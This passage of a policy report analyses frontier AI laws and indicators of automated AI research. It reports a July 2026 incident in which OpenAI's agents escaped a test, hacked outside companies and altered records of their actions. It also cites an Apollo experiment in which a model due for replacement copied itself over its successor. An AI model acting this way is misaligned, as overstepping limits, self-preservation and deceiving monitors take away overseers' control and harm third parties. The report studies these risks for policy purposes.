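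The Illinois rules on internal use are otherwise similar to those in the other frontier AI laws. Large developers must regularly send summaries of internal risk assessments to the state's emergency management and homeland security agency, and they must report critical incidents to that agency and the Attorney General within 72 hours, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). The act also creates confidential reporting channels and protects employees who raise safety concerns, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

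The audit is the most useful addition for internal models. A California official who receives a quarterly summary has little to compare it with, whereas an auditor inside the company could check whether staff carried out the assessments it describes. But because the audit only tests compliance, an auditor has no reason to ask for a record of how much research AI agents do unless the act or the company's framework requires one.

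The audits also start late. Illinois's whistleblower rules take effect in January 2027, but its framework and audit requirements do not take effect until January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). By comparison, Claude took about half a year to reach the point of leading 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research.

In September 2026, California returned to the subject of outside checking with SB 813, on independent verification of AI, and AB 1405, on AI auditors. These bills are relevant to internal use mainly because they address who is competent to check a company's claims.

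Among lawyers, Levi and colleagues see the three state laws as an emerging patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine sees them as a de facto national standard, because developers will operate their models in those states and everywhere else. That reasoning works well for products but less well for a research model, which operates only where the company chooses to run it.

### The European code and its reach

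The EU published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter covers models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such risk, a threshold one-tenth of the American one.

Signatories give their safety framework and a report on each model to the European Commission's AI Office. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts this with SB 53, which makes companies publish material that goes directly to regulators under the AI Act. Deadlines for a first report on a serious incident range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, through five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, to 15 days for some other harms. Signatories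 also promise to use independent evaluators, with some exceptions, and not to retaliate against staff who take concerns to the authorities.

The code comes closer to addressing automated research than the state laws do. It includes the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities that signatories should consider when identifying systemic risks, and it expects companies to assess risk throughout a model's life, including before release. But this concerns what a model can do, so a company could report a high score on a research benchmark without disclosing how much of its own research it had automated.

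The AI Act's reach over internal use is also limited. The Act regulates general-purpose models that a company places on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Its recitals, the explanatory passages before the legal articles, exclude a company's own model when the company uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights.

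Suppose an American company trains a model in Texas, uses it only in San Francisco to design experiments, and never gives European customers access to it. The AI Office could argue that the model is essential to a product because it helped to build the chatbot that the company sells in Europe. The company could answer that the Act regulates the chatbot, not every tool used to make it. The recital's wording allows both positions. The Act applies more clearly if the company plans to release the research model in Europe later, since the duties then extend back into development. For models that exist only to do research, which matter most to this report, the Act's application is least clear.

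| | EU code of practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Signatories with systemic-risk models, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most internal-use duties also require revenue above $500 million | California's thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Frontier developers, with most duties on large ones |
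| What companies publish | Summaries where needed | Framework; report on each released model | Framework; report on each released model | Framework; report on each released model |
| What goes to an authority | Framework and model reports | Summary of internal-use risk assessments every three months | Summary of internal-use risk assessments every three months | Regular summary of internal-use risk assessments |
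| Incident deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
| Whistleblowers | Promise not to retaliate | Protection for safety staff; anonymous channel at large developers | No protection in the act | Protection and confidential channels |
| Outside checks | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | None required | None required | Annual independent audit |
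| Start | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 |

### What SB 53 took from the California Report

SB 53 is the clearest case of expert work reaching a legislature. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom asked three scholars to advise the state: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their working group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) on 17 June 2025. The report sets out eight principles under the motto "trust but verify". The group took no position on any particular bill.

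The act's opening findings mention the working group and its report. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection told legislators that the bill "seeks to implement the report's recommendations" and matched several of its provisions to pages in the report.

SB 53 follows the report most fully on transparency. Bommasani and colleagues wanted companies to publish information about their systems, and the act requires them to publish frameworks and model reports. But the working group also wanted policymakers to develop clear standards for that information, and the act leaves those standards largely to the companies.

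The provisions on internal use also draw on the report. The working group warned that capable systems might deceive people and evade oversight, and noted that rules on internal deployment are common for other high-risk technologies. The committee quotes this passage to explain why companies should send the state summaries of risk assessments. Late amendments made those summaries confidential.

The working group recommended tracking adverse events, meaning harms and failures that arise in practice, through compulsory reports from developers and voluntary reports from users. SB 53 does this, although officials have to review the developers' reports and can choose whether to review the users'. The working group mainly discussed harms after a model's release, but the act also covers incidents inside a company and requires a place on the reporting form to indicate whether internal use was involved.

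The working group suggested that whistleblower protection might cover more than breaches of the law, because a company can act dangerously without breaking the law. SB 53 protects safety staff who reasonably believe there is a catastrophic danger, even if nobody has broken a rule.

SB 53 leaves out most of the proposed third-party assessment. Bommasani and colleagues recommended outside evaluation and safe harbours, which are legal protections for evaluators. The act only requires large developers to describe how they use third parties and to state how far third parties took part in assessments. Legislators removed a plan for independent audits starting in 2030. The working group had named whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public-facing information sharing as key instruments of transparency. The act's findings repeat that sentence but omit third-party evaluations.

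Legislators also disregarded the working group's warning against thresholds based on a developer's size, which the business groups had quoted to them. But they accepted its advice to keep thresholds under review. From January 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of frontier models and developers.

The report influenced the other states indirectly, through California's act. New York amended its act to match California's, and the Illinois Senate Republicans describe SB 315 as modelled on both states' laws. The Illinois audit requirement seems to have a separate origin, since Bommasani and colleagues mention that legislators in Illinois and New York were already considering bills with annual audits.

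Some provisions also resemble proposals from Apollo Research. Stix and colleagues wanted safety policies to cover scheming, and SB 53 requires frameworks to cover models that circumvent oversight. They also wanted companies to share sensitive information selectively with government, which the quarterly summaries provide for. The resemblance does not establish influence, and the California Report is a better-documented source for both ideas. The committee cites an Apollo experiment in which a model due for replacement copied itself over the new version. This citation shows that Apollo's evidence reached legislators, but not that its policy advice did.

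### The July 2026 incident under the statutes

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argues in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose the most prominent internal incident so far, in which its internal agents reached the open internet and hacked into other companies' systems. The laws' definitions mostly support this claim, but it is too strong for California's SB 53.

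New York's RAISE Act does not cover the July 2026 incident because it takes effect in January 2027. California's SB 53 was already in force, so whether it covers the incident depends on how the act defines a critical safety incident.

Two kinds of incident must involve death or bodily injury. One is unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and the other is loss of control of a frontier model. OpenAI plausibly lost control of its agents, but there is no report that anyone was hurt, so neither provision applies. Late amendments had narrowed certain kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm.

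The act also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The agents' conduct closely fits part of the act's definition of catastrophic risk, because they carried out a cyberattack and evaded their developer's control. But nobody has reported harm close to the thresholds for casualties or property damage that the definition also requires. A fall in a company's share price wouldn't count as property damage, because the act excludes lost equity value.

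The remaining provision covers a frontier model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. It applies even if no one is hurt. OpenAI's agents tried to alter the records of what they had done, which looks like deception aimed at OpenAI's monitoring.

One of OpenAI's two defences would be that the agents were taking cybersecurity tests, because the act excludes a model's deception of its developer during an evaluation designed to elicit that deception. But OpenAI had designed the tests to measure hacking, so the exclusion probably wouldn't help unless OpenAI had also been testing for deception.

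OpenAI could make a stronger argument by disputing that the episode demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. The act doesn't define how large an increase must be to count as material. A regulator could argue that agents that break out of a test and attack a real company have shown much of the capability needed for a catastrophic cyberattack. OpenAI could answer that a break-in at one AI company falls far short of $1 billion in damage.

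SB 53 arguably required a report to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery, and a cautious company would have filed one. But the law did not clearly require a report, which is a serious weakness because the company makes the first judgement about whether its own incident qualifies. Fist and colleagues are right if they meant disclosure to the public, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law and the state's annual summary, due from January 2027, must be anonymised.

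New York will have the same uncertainty when its act takes effect, because it copied the definition. The act's 72-hour deadline speeds up reporting but doesn't clarify which incidents must be reported.

### No duty to report research automation

Fist and colleagues also observe that neither state law requires any disclosure specific to automated research. Under both statutes, a company's framework, public model reports and incident forms need not include the share of research tasks that AI systems lead, how often people review agents' work or how the company divides its computing power.

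Several safeguards from the 2025 reports are also missing from the American laws. Under the state laws, developers may wait until the next quarterly summary to report a dangerous capability that hasn't yet led to an incident. The laws don't require staff to understand the safety-critical details of agents' work, and they give officials no right to test a model during development.

The federal government came close to regularly collecting its own information about frontier AI development. According to Fist and colleagues, in January 2024 it used the Defense Production Act, which gives the president emergency powers over industry, to gather this information privately. In September it proposed a rule to make the reporting permanent, but never finalised it. Under the rule, the government would have received information while models were still in development, although information about training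 runs does not measure how much research AI systems do. Bills now before Congress would cover some internal models.

The committee's analysis for California's legislators mentions that a sufficiently advanced AI could be used to create its own successor. The act they passed addresses some of the disasters that might follow but does not require measuring the automation itself.

Writing indicators into a statute has risks. Anthropic and OpenAI measure automation differently, and a law that chose one measure now might choose a poor one. Companies could also change how they classify work to look better. Fist and colleagues criticize how little the law reveals, but they still recommend that companies publish these indicators voluntarily and that legal mandates focus on risk management. Governments would then depend on companies' willingness to publish the indicators.

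New York may be able to act without another statute, because the RAISE Act lets its new office consider additional reporting or publication requirements where they would help safety and transparency. The office could ask for a few indicators, see which are useful and revise them as companies change how they work. But California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature.

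## The CSET workshop and its indicators

CSET held a closed workshop in July 2025 that considered what information regulators should ask companies for about automated AI research. The resulting report, *When AI Builds AI*, was published in January 2026. It lists 14 possible indicators of automated AI research and explains why such data might not settle the experts' disagreement about where automation leads.

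### Who took part and what they concluded

The workshop lasted a day and a half and brought together AI researchers, policy experts and forecasters from frontier companies, government, universities and civil society. They met under the Chatham House rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it.

Helen Toner, the center's interim executive director and a former member of OpenAI's board, recalled one argument from the workshop in February 2026, on the *Approaching the AI Event Horizon?* episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Four participants argued so hard in the first session that they carried on through the coffee break: Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, Ryan Greenblatt of the safety organisation Redwood Research, Thomas Larsen and Sayash Kapoor. Larsen co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which progress accelerates sharply once AI automates AI research.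 Kapoor, of Princeton, wrote *AI as Normal Technology* with Arvind Narayanan. They expect gradual change, as with electricity or the internet.

Fourteen people wrote the report. Toner and five others, including Steve Newman of the Golden Gate Institute for AI and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, organised the workshop or led the drafting. The remaining authors include Greenblatt, *AI 2027* co-author Larsen, Stephanie Ballard of Microsoft and Ashwin Acharya, whose own work on internal models appeared the same month as the workshop. Kapoor, the best-known sceptic at the workshop, and Carlini contributed to the discussion but could not join the writing. The report still addresses the sceptics' views, and CSET adapted two of its diagrams from a post by Kapoor.

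The report has five takeaways:

1. Increasingly automated AI research could cause a major strategic surprise, which justifies preparing now.
2. Frontier companies already use AI to speed up their research, and they use it more as models improve.
3. Experts disagree about how fast and how consequential automation will be, and new data may not resolve this.
4. Better indicators would be valuable anyway, because existing evidence is too poor to measure or forecast the trend.
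5. Well-designed transparency efforts could supply those indicators, which the first frontier AI laws do not focus on.

"Strategic surprise" here means that a company could speed up its research enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems began to operate outside the company. Participants differed widely on how likely this was, but they broadly agreed that it was possible and that governments should prepare for it. This agreement is fairly weak, because someone who put the chance at 1 percent and someone who put it at 50 percent could both accept it.

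The evidence that companies were already using AI in this way was largely anecdotal. One successful researcher said that on well-chosen tasks, models did in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. An employee of a frontier company was using internal tools to generate about a thousand training environments (simulated tasks on which a model practises), far more than he could have built himself. CSET acknowledged that other studies of AI and productivity had mixed results, and that in one, AI tools had slowed programmers down. But AI researchers are unusually well placed to benefit, because they know what their models are bad at and can build the next model to suit their own work.

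### Four models of automation

Participants repeatedly talked past one another because they had different views of what happens as AI takes over more of the work. CSET describes four such views. Two of them start from what it calls the productivity-multiplier model, in which AI automates a growing share of research and the resulting gains feed back into more research.

In the scenario that ends in an explosion, AI might at first make research 20 percent more productive. As AI systems take on longer and harder tasks, the productivity multiplier rises to 10, then 100, then 1,000. Some tasks are hard to automate at first, but research is by then moving so fast that they are soon automated too. People understand less and less of the work and eventually do almost none of it.

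In the version that ends in a fizzle, AI automates more and more of the research, but capabilities level off early because the extra research doesn't yield enough to keep the gains compounding. A simplified calculation shows how similar this can look at first to a version in which the gains keep compounding. If each round of improvement makes possible another round 95 percent as large, all the rounds together add up to 20 times the first. If each round is instead 105 percent as large as the last, the total has no limit. Yet the third round differs by only about a fifth between the two cases, and rough measurements could easily miss that.

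The third picture is Amdahl's law, introduced earlier. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. For the earlier case, in which 80 percent of the work became ten times faster, this gives 1 / (0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6. In CSET's version, AI writes the code and runs the experiments but can't devise whole research programmes or operate data centres. Research then moves at a manageable pace, and people stay closely involved.

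Under the formula, faster agents add little while people still do a fifth of the work, but if agents do 99 percent of it a hundred times faster, the whole becomes about 50 times faster. A thousandfold speed-up requires the part left to people to shrink to less than a thousandth of the original work. An explosion therefore depends less on how fast the agents are than on whether anything remains that only people can do. Toner named that question as one of the two core disagreements at the workshop. The other was how soon something else, such as a shortage of chips, would hold research back if AI did replace everyone.

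In the expanding-pie model, the work itself changes. As AI takes over existing tasks, researchers find that further progress needs new kinds of contribution that AI can't yet make. Toner compared this to programming, where people stopped punching cards and writing machine-level code and moved on to other work. On this view, research may go very fast, but people remain central to it.

The models are hard to tell apart in practice. For example, human code review is now the constraint at Anthropic. It could be an old task that AI hasn't yet taken over, as in Amdahl's law, or one that has grown because agents write so much code, as in the expanding pie model. Someone who expects an explosion would see it as the next task to automate.

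Toner found it more useful to ask how long the lead-up to rapid progress lasts, how steep the rise is and how high the ceiling is. People tend to give the fast answer to all three questions or the slow answer to all three, and she thought the mixed cases deserved more attention. Her own default expectation was close to a mixed case in which AI levels off above human ability.

Participants also disagreed about what automated AI research would do to the rest of the world. Some thought it was obvious that a system able to do AI research could soon do almost anything, since it could train itself or another model to do it. Others expected such a system to need costly data from each new field. According to CSET, the answer depends largely on how little data a system needs to learn a new task, and on whether simulation or automated experiments can replace slow trial and error in a field. If AI transfers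 poorly to other fields, an automated laboratory might not have large effects outside it for years. Governments could use that time to respond, but only if they knew the laboratory had been automated.

### Why more data may not settle the dispute

The report's most discouraging finding is that each side can explain away evidence for the other's view. When the workshop met, leading models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expected slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could blame the software connecting the models to the computer and predict that performance would jump once engineers improved it.

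Evidence of success is also compatible with both views. Someone who expects rapid progress may point to the growing share of research tasks that AI can do, and argue that automating these will speed up the automation of the rest. A sceptic can reply that AI is taking the tasks that are easiest to describe and score. In that case, rapid progress only brings researchers sooner to the tasks that AI can't do.

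Carlini kept pressing the others at the workshop to name the first observable event on which they would disagree. They couldn't think of one that would happen in the next few years. He later brought Kapoor and Narayanan together with three of the *AI 2027* authors to write *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Asterisk published in November 2025. Both groups expected AI to keep improving on most existing benchmarks, possibly beating human experts on all the main ones by 2027 or 2028, but thought it might still fail at booking a flight in 2029. They agreed that automating part of AI research would speed up progress, but not dramatically, because something else would then limit it.

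This overlap is understandable, because even the *AI 2027* forecasters expected the dramatic changes to come later. Their median dates for AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do were 2030, 2033 and 2035. But the overlap means that the figures companies have published since, such as Claude leading 26 percent of Anthropic's research, fit both views. Evidence that would distinguish the two views might appear only once AI had taken over nearly all the work, when a government would have little time to act on it.

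The problem may ease somewhat with time, because an excuse that is reasonable for a year becomes less so after five, especially if whoever gives it said beforehand how long the obstacle should last. According to the essay, joint work was continuing on metrics that could distinguish its two futures early.

### The sceptics' best case

Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that AI's impacts would be slow even if capabilities kept advancing rapidly. Somebody has to turn a model into a useful product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to adapt to it. An AI system can't remove those limits by improving its own design, so Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect recursive self-improvement to lead to superintelligence.

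Medicine is a good example. On the same podcast as Toner, Abhi Mahajan, who works on AI for cancer treatment, explained that a drug's toxicity may take months or years to appear, and that researchers can detect it only by observing the drug's effects in a living body. AI could quickly propose many promising drugs without shortening that wait. Kapoor and Narayanan think the most general forms of AI will also depend on this kind of real-world feedback, which would limit how fast a company could develop them in a laboratory.

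They also doubted that self-improvement was near. The best recent evidence for that doubt comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), in which Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in model credit, further credit for chips and full internet access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

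The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had sensible ideas, similar to those of the human researchers, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half their model credit unspent. AI reviewers repeatedly pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats. A second run of one question, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, went similarly.

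This is a more informative test than submitting AI-written papers to a conference. When NeurIPS reran its review process with a second committee, the results suggested that about half the accepted papers would have been rejected the second time. A company can also submit many papers and announce only the successes. But Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Newer models have since replaced both models tested. Toner and Newman, who helped lead the drafting of the workshop report, are among the co-authors, so the study isn't only the work of committed sceptics.

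It also shows why such failures are hard to interpret. A sceptic will see a lack of scientific judgement that more engineering can't supply, while an optimist will see wasting a budget and ignoring a page limit as the sort of faults that companies train away.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, answers the argument about external limits in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years and to come out capable enough to make such estimates of its limits irrelevant. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

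Kapoor and Narayanan's case is weaker on safety than on economics. They hold that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, but a company that lets agents operate freely on its own servers has deployed them in every sense that matters for an accident. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face although no product, customer or change in the law was involved. In May 2026 they acknowledged that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt AI, but they expect defences across society to contain such misuse.

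In the Asterisk essay, both groups agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous and that governments should watch for one. They also wanted independent auditors to evaluate models during training and companies to be required to disclose their safety measures.

### What to measure

CSET sorts its indicators into general abilities that automated research would require, benchmarks for AI research itself, and signs from inside companies. The indicators come from a longer list that workshop participants generated and ranked. The report marks some as especially feasible to collect now and some as especially valuable.

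| Group | Indicator | Feasible now | Most valuable |
|---|---|---|---|
| General abilities | Completing tasks that take people a long time | Yes | Yes |
| | Completing "messy" tasks | | Yes |
| | Learning new facts, skills and ideas on the job | | Yes |
| Research benchmarks | Software and hardware engineering | Yes | |
| | Conducting experiments | Yes | |
| | Ideation | | |
| | Strategy and leadership | | |
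| Signs inside companies | How companies divide research spending | | |
| | Whom they hire and lay off | | |
| | Size and sophistication of tasks they delegate to AI | | Yes |
| | Which tasks make up AI research | | |
| | Gap between internal and public models | Yes | |
| | Measured pace of AI research | Yes | Yes |
| | Researchers' own impressions | Yes | Yes |

General abilities can give early warning of automated AI research, because a model must have them before it can do most of the research. CSET expects that a high degree of automation will require AI to reliably complete tasks that would take a person several months or more. METR already tracks the length of tasks that models can complete, and the trend has been fairly steady. Tests contain few messy tasks because tidy ones are easier to score. Messy tasks have vague instructions, depend on a lot of background or on other people,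 and may have no clear measure of success. Models were also poor at learning on the job. They had only their original training and whatever someone supplied for the task, so they didn't remember what they had learned a month earlier, as a new employee would.

The benchmarks fall into four levels, which the earlier example of improving a model's mathematics can illustrate. At the lowest level, engineering, AI writes and debugs the training code. At the second, it runs the experiment by training one model on each ordering of the data and comparing the scores. At the third, ideation, it proposes that the ordering might matter and interprets the result. At the highest, strategy and leadership, it decides to use the company's chips for improving mathematics.

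Benchmarks existed for the lower two rungs, but CSET knew of none for the upper two. This gap is serious because a company can't fully automate its research without reaching the top rung, and evidence of progress there may not appear until shortly before full automation. As a partial remedy, the report suggests measuring how long AI takes to master each rung. If AI took three years to master engineering and one year to master experiments, for instance, it might master the next rung soon. This assumes that the rungs are comparable, which sceptics dispute.

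Realistic tests of the upper rungs would need a working laboratory's code, data and records of past experiments. Companies keep theirs private, and a model may already have been trained on public ones. Kirgis and colleagues used unpublished papers instead, which took days of expert work for each one. Companies also have trouble with measurement. According to Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*, Anthropic has admitted that it is getting harder to rule out that its models have crossed its thresholds for AI research. The article urges governments to support better metrics, such as those the research organisation GovAI has proposed.

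Information from inside companies shows what AI is doing there, though it tends to arrive after the fact. Spending can show how far managers trust AI agents, for example if a company gives half its experimental computing power to experiments the agents designed. Layoffs of junior engineers might suggest that a company expects to automate their work, but if automation came quickly, agents could take over that work long before the company changed its hiring plans. A record of researchers' tasks would help test the expanding-pie model by showing whether new jobs for humans kept appearing.

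Some companies track the pace of research by measuring how much computing power they need to train a model to a fixed standard. A new method that halves this amount lets the same chips do twice as much training. The measure doesn't separate AI's contribution from that of human researchers, so a company could also improve the figure by hiring better people. A government would learn more by comparing it with the size of the tasks that AI handles. If agents did far more of the work every quarter while the pace of research stayed level, that would favour Amdahl's law or a fizzle. If both rose together, an explosion would look more plausible, although extra chips or staff could produce the same pattern.

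Researchers' impressions are easy to collect and can reveal things no metric was designed to measure, such as which parts of the work still need a person. CSET warns that they can also mislead. Researchers at companies that sell AI may also have reasons to be enthusiastic.

CSET marked the size of the tasks that companies delegate as a most valuable indicator, but not as one that was feasible to collect at the time. It did not mark any benchmark as most valuable. Eight months later, Anthropic published a version of the task-size indicator when it announced how much of its research Claude led. At least one company could evidently collect this information once it decided to, though not by a method that other companies share.

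The gap between internal and public models should be easy to report, since doing so requires little more than a date and a comparison. Even so, Toner said in February 2026 that she didn't know how large the gap was. Her impression was that it was not huge, but she had no inside information.

### The argument over mandatory disclosure

The workshop did not settle on strong policy recommendations, so CSET sets out options. Participants were most interested in transparency. They generally wanted more of it but disagreed about whether to make it compulsory, and about which information companies should publish and which they should share only with the government.

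One option is to split reporting into a confidential tier and a public one. A company might tell officials in confidence how many of its chips run AI-designed experiments, and publish only a general description of how it uses AI in research. The US government could collect the confidential information through CAISI's voluntary partnerships with companies. To make reporting mandatory, it could use the Defense Production Act or ask Congress for a new power.

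Some of the arguments against mandatory disclosure came from people who had worked in government. Some of them praised frontier companies' willingness to share information with agencies informally. A strict legal duty might make the companies more guarded, for example by giving their lawyers more say over what officials hear. An engineer might then wait for the quarterly form to report a worrying result instead of phoning an official.

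A law could also lock in the wrong measure. Suppose a legislature had required companies in early 2025 to report the share of their code that AI writes. At Anthropic that share has since passed 90 percent, so it can barely rise further, even if agents take over much more of the research. CSET therefore suggests that officials also use softer methods, such as informal requests and invited testimony.

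On the other hand, the information companies volunteer is of poor quality. They have little incentive to spend money collecting awkward statistics, and some of what they do collect is commercially sensitive. They may also choose what to release with investors in mind.

Two later cases support this complaint. In July 2026, OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues found no mention of this in the 81-page safety document that accompanied the release. In May, Google had claimed that a team of agents built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues pointed out that the prompt was many thousands of lines long and that Google had not released the prompt, code or logs. Without these, outsiders could not check whether the agents had copied existing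 software.

The officials' experience deserves some weight, but informal sharing depends on trust between particular people and can end when they change jobs or fall out. It also gives legislators and the public no information. Disclosure has not obviously declined under the first mandates. Anthropic published its most detailed figures nine months after SB 53 took effect, though this is only modest evidence because the law does not require such figures and outsiders cannot see whether private conversations have become more guarded.

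The danger of outdated metrics seems easier to manage. A legislature can require companies to report on automated research and let an agency choose and revise the metrics. New York's new office may be able to do something similar. Toner wanted companies to update their metrics continuously instead of whenever they release a model, and wanted outsiders to check them. She complained in February that industry lobbying kept removing audit requirements from bills, but Illinois enacted one that July.

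Legally protected whistleblowers can reveal some of what forms and phone calls would miss. CSET cites SB 53 as an example of a law that protects staff who report dangerous but lawful conduct.

### Options beyond transparency

CSET also wants companies to manage the risks of using their own models for research. Several companies already treat the ability to automate AI research as a trigger for stronger safeguards, but their policies are at an early stage. CSET asks legislators writing broader AI laws to consider covering internal use explicitly, partly because it is unclear how far the AI Act covers such use.

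Some measures would be worth taking whether or not automation leads to an explosion, including better defences against cyberattacks, emergency plans for a sudden jump in capabilities, and preparation for upheaval in the labour market. Toner added disease monitoring and ways to tell real content from fake. The workshop report comes closest here to Kapoor and Narayanan, who prefer strengthening society's defences to restricting what AI companies may release. They ask for stronger justification when a government acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who didn't cause it or bypasses the normal legislative process. By that standard, a modest reporting duty passed by a legislature would be easy to defend, though using emergency powers to demand the same data would be harder to justify.

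Computing power would matter more if agents did the research. A company can't quickly double its staff of good scientists, but with twice the chips it could run twice as many copies of an automated researcher, or run them faster. More efficient models would not remove this advantage, since the company with more chips could run more of those too. Controls on chip exports could therefore slow a rival country's research as well as its products. Kapoor and Narayanan regard such controls as a modest intervention, and think they do much less to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading.

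Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have tended to follow closely behind the best private ones, so people commonly assume the gap is small, and some policies rely on this. If automated research sped up progress enough for the leading companies to pull away, that assumption would fail, and outsiders could no longer use open-weight models to judge what those companies had.

The United States can't require disclosure from foreign companies outside its jurisdiction. CSET suggests that the United States and its allies consider using their intelligence services to learn how far those companies have automated their research, especially if the companies don't take part in voluntary schemes. Analysts would face the same dispute over what the indicators mean, with less complete data and no way to question the companies' engineers.

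## Early 2026: what to measure and what to disclose

In January 2026, CSET asked for better indicators of automated AI research but left open how companies should calculate them and who should see the results. Two papers addressed those questions that spring. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), published in March by the research organisation GovAI, proposed 14 metrics. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026), published in April, listed 15 questions that companies should answer about the models they use internally. A third paper, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), published in March, reported what 25 AI researchers expected from automation and which measures they thought would work.

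### The GovAI metrics

Chan and colleagues wanted data on how much of the research is done by AI, how fast AI is progressing and how well people oversee the work, because benchmarks don't show whether a company lets its models do research or whether anyone checks the results.

They define oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. The "oversight gap" is the difference between the oversight the work needs and the oversight it gets. If agents begin to write ten times as much code while staff review the same amount as before, the gap widens. Automation can also narrow the gap. Agents leave detailed logs, and a company can monitor them continuously in a way human employees would not tolerate. Researchers who no longer write routine code also have more time for checking, though they may spend it on making models more capable.

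A preliminary workshop and survey informed the list. The participants included Helen Toner of CSET; David Owen, who had interviewed researchers about automation in 2024; and Annika Hallensleben, a co-author of Apollo Research's 2025 report on internal deployment. The paper doesn't report the survey's results, so the case for each metric rests on the authors' reasoning.

The table groups the metrics by what they reveal. The last column gives the paper's rating of how sensitive each one is.

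| What it reveals | Metric | Who should collect it | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | Division of computing power among activities | Companies; governments, in confidence; outside researchers, from public sources | High |
| Automation | Computing costs as a share of research spending (capital share) | Companies; governments, in confidence | Moderate |
| Automation, progress | Scores on tests of AI research skills | Companies | Low |
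| Automation, progress | Yearly fall in the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance | Nobody named | Low to moderate |
| Automation, oversight | AI involvement in high-stakes decisions | Companies; governments, in confidence; outside researchers, to design surveys | High |
| Automation, oversight | How researchers spend their time | Companies; outside researchers, to build the software | Low to moderate |
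| Automation, oversight | What AI systems may do, and with whose approval | Companies | Moderate to high |
| All three | Trials comparing people, AI systems and mixed teams | Companies | Low to moderate |
| All three | Staff surveys on AI use and productivity | Companies; outside researchers, to design surveys | Low |
| All three | Number, seniority and performance of researchers | Companies; outside researchers, from public sources | Moderate to high |
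| Oversight | Share of planted sabotage attempts that a company catches | Nobody named | Low to moderate |
| Oversight | Tests for misaligned behaviour | Nobody named | Low to moderate |
| Oversight | Defects in AI-generated work, by level of review | Companies | Moderate to high |
| Oversight | Attempts by AI systems to subvert real research | Companies; governments, in confidence | Moderate to high |

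Three rows name nobody, presumably because the recommendations concentrate on metrics that Chan and colleagues considered neglected.

Under the metric on high-stakes decisions, managers approving a large training run would record whether AI proposed the options, analysed the data or made a recommendation that they adopted largely unchanged. Anthropic's published figures don't show this, and a company can report that AI leads 26 percent of its research without revealing it. The answers would be subjective, though, and managers might understate AI's role to protect their reputations.

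### Capital share

Capital share is among the easiest metrics to calculate, because companies already track the figures for budgets and taxes:

capital share = computing costs for research ÷ total research spending × 100

As agents take over work that people used to do, the share of a company's research spending that goes to computing rather than salaries should rise. But that share can rise for other reasons too. The figures below are for an imaginary company that spends $5 billion on research in its first year. The other columns show three possible second years.

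| Invented figures, in $ billion | Year 1 | Year 2: more agents | Year 2: larger training runs | Year 2: computing prices double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and experiments | 3 | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| Running agents for research | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Staff and other costs | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Capital share | 80% | 89% | 89% | 89% |
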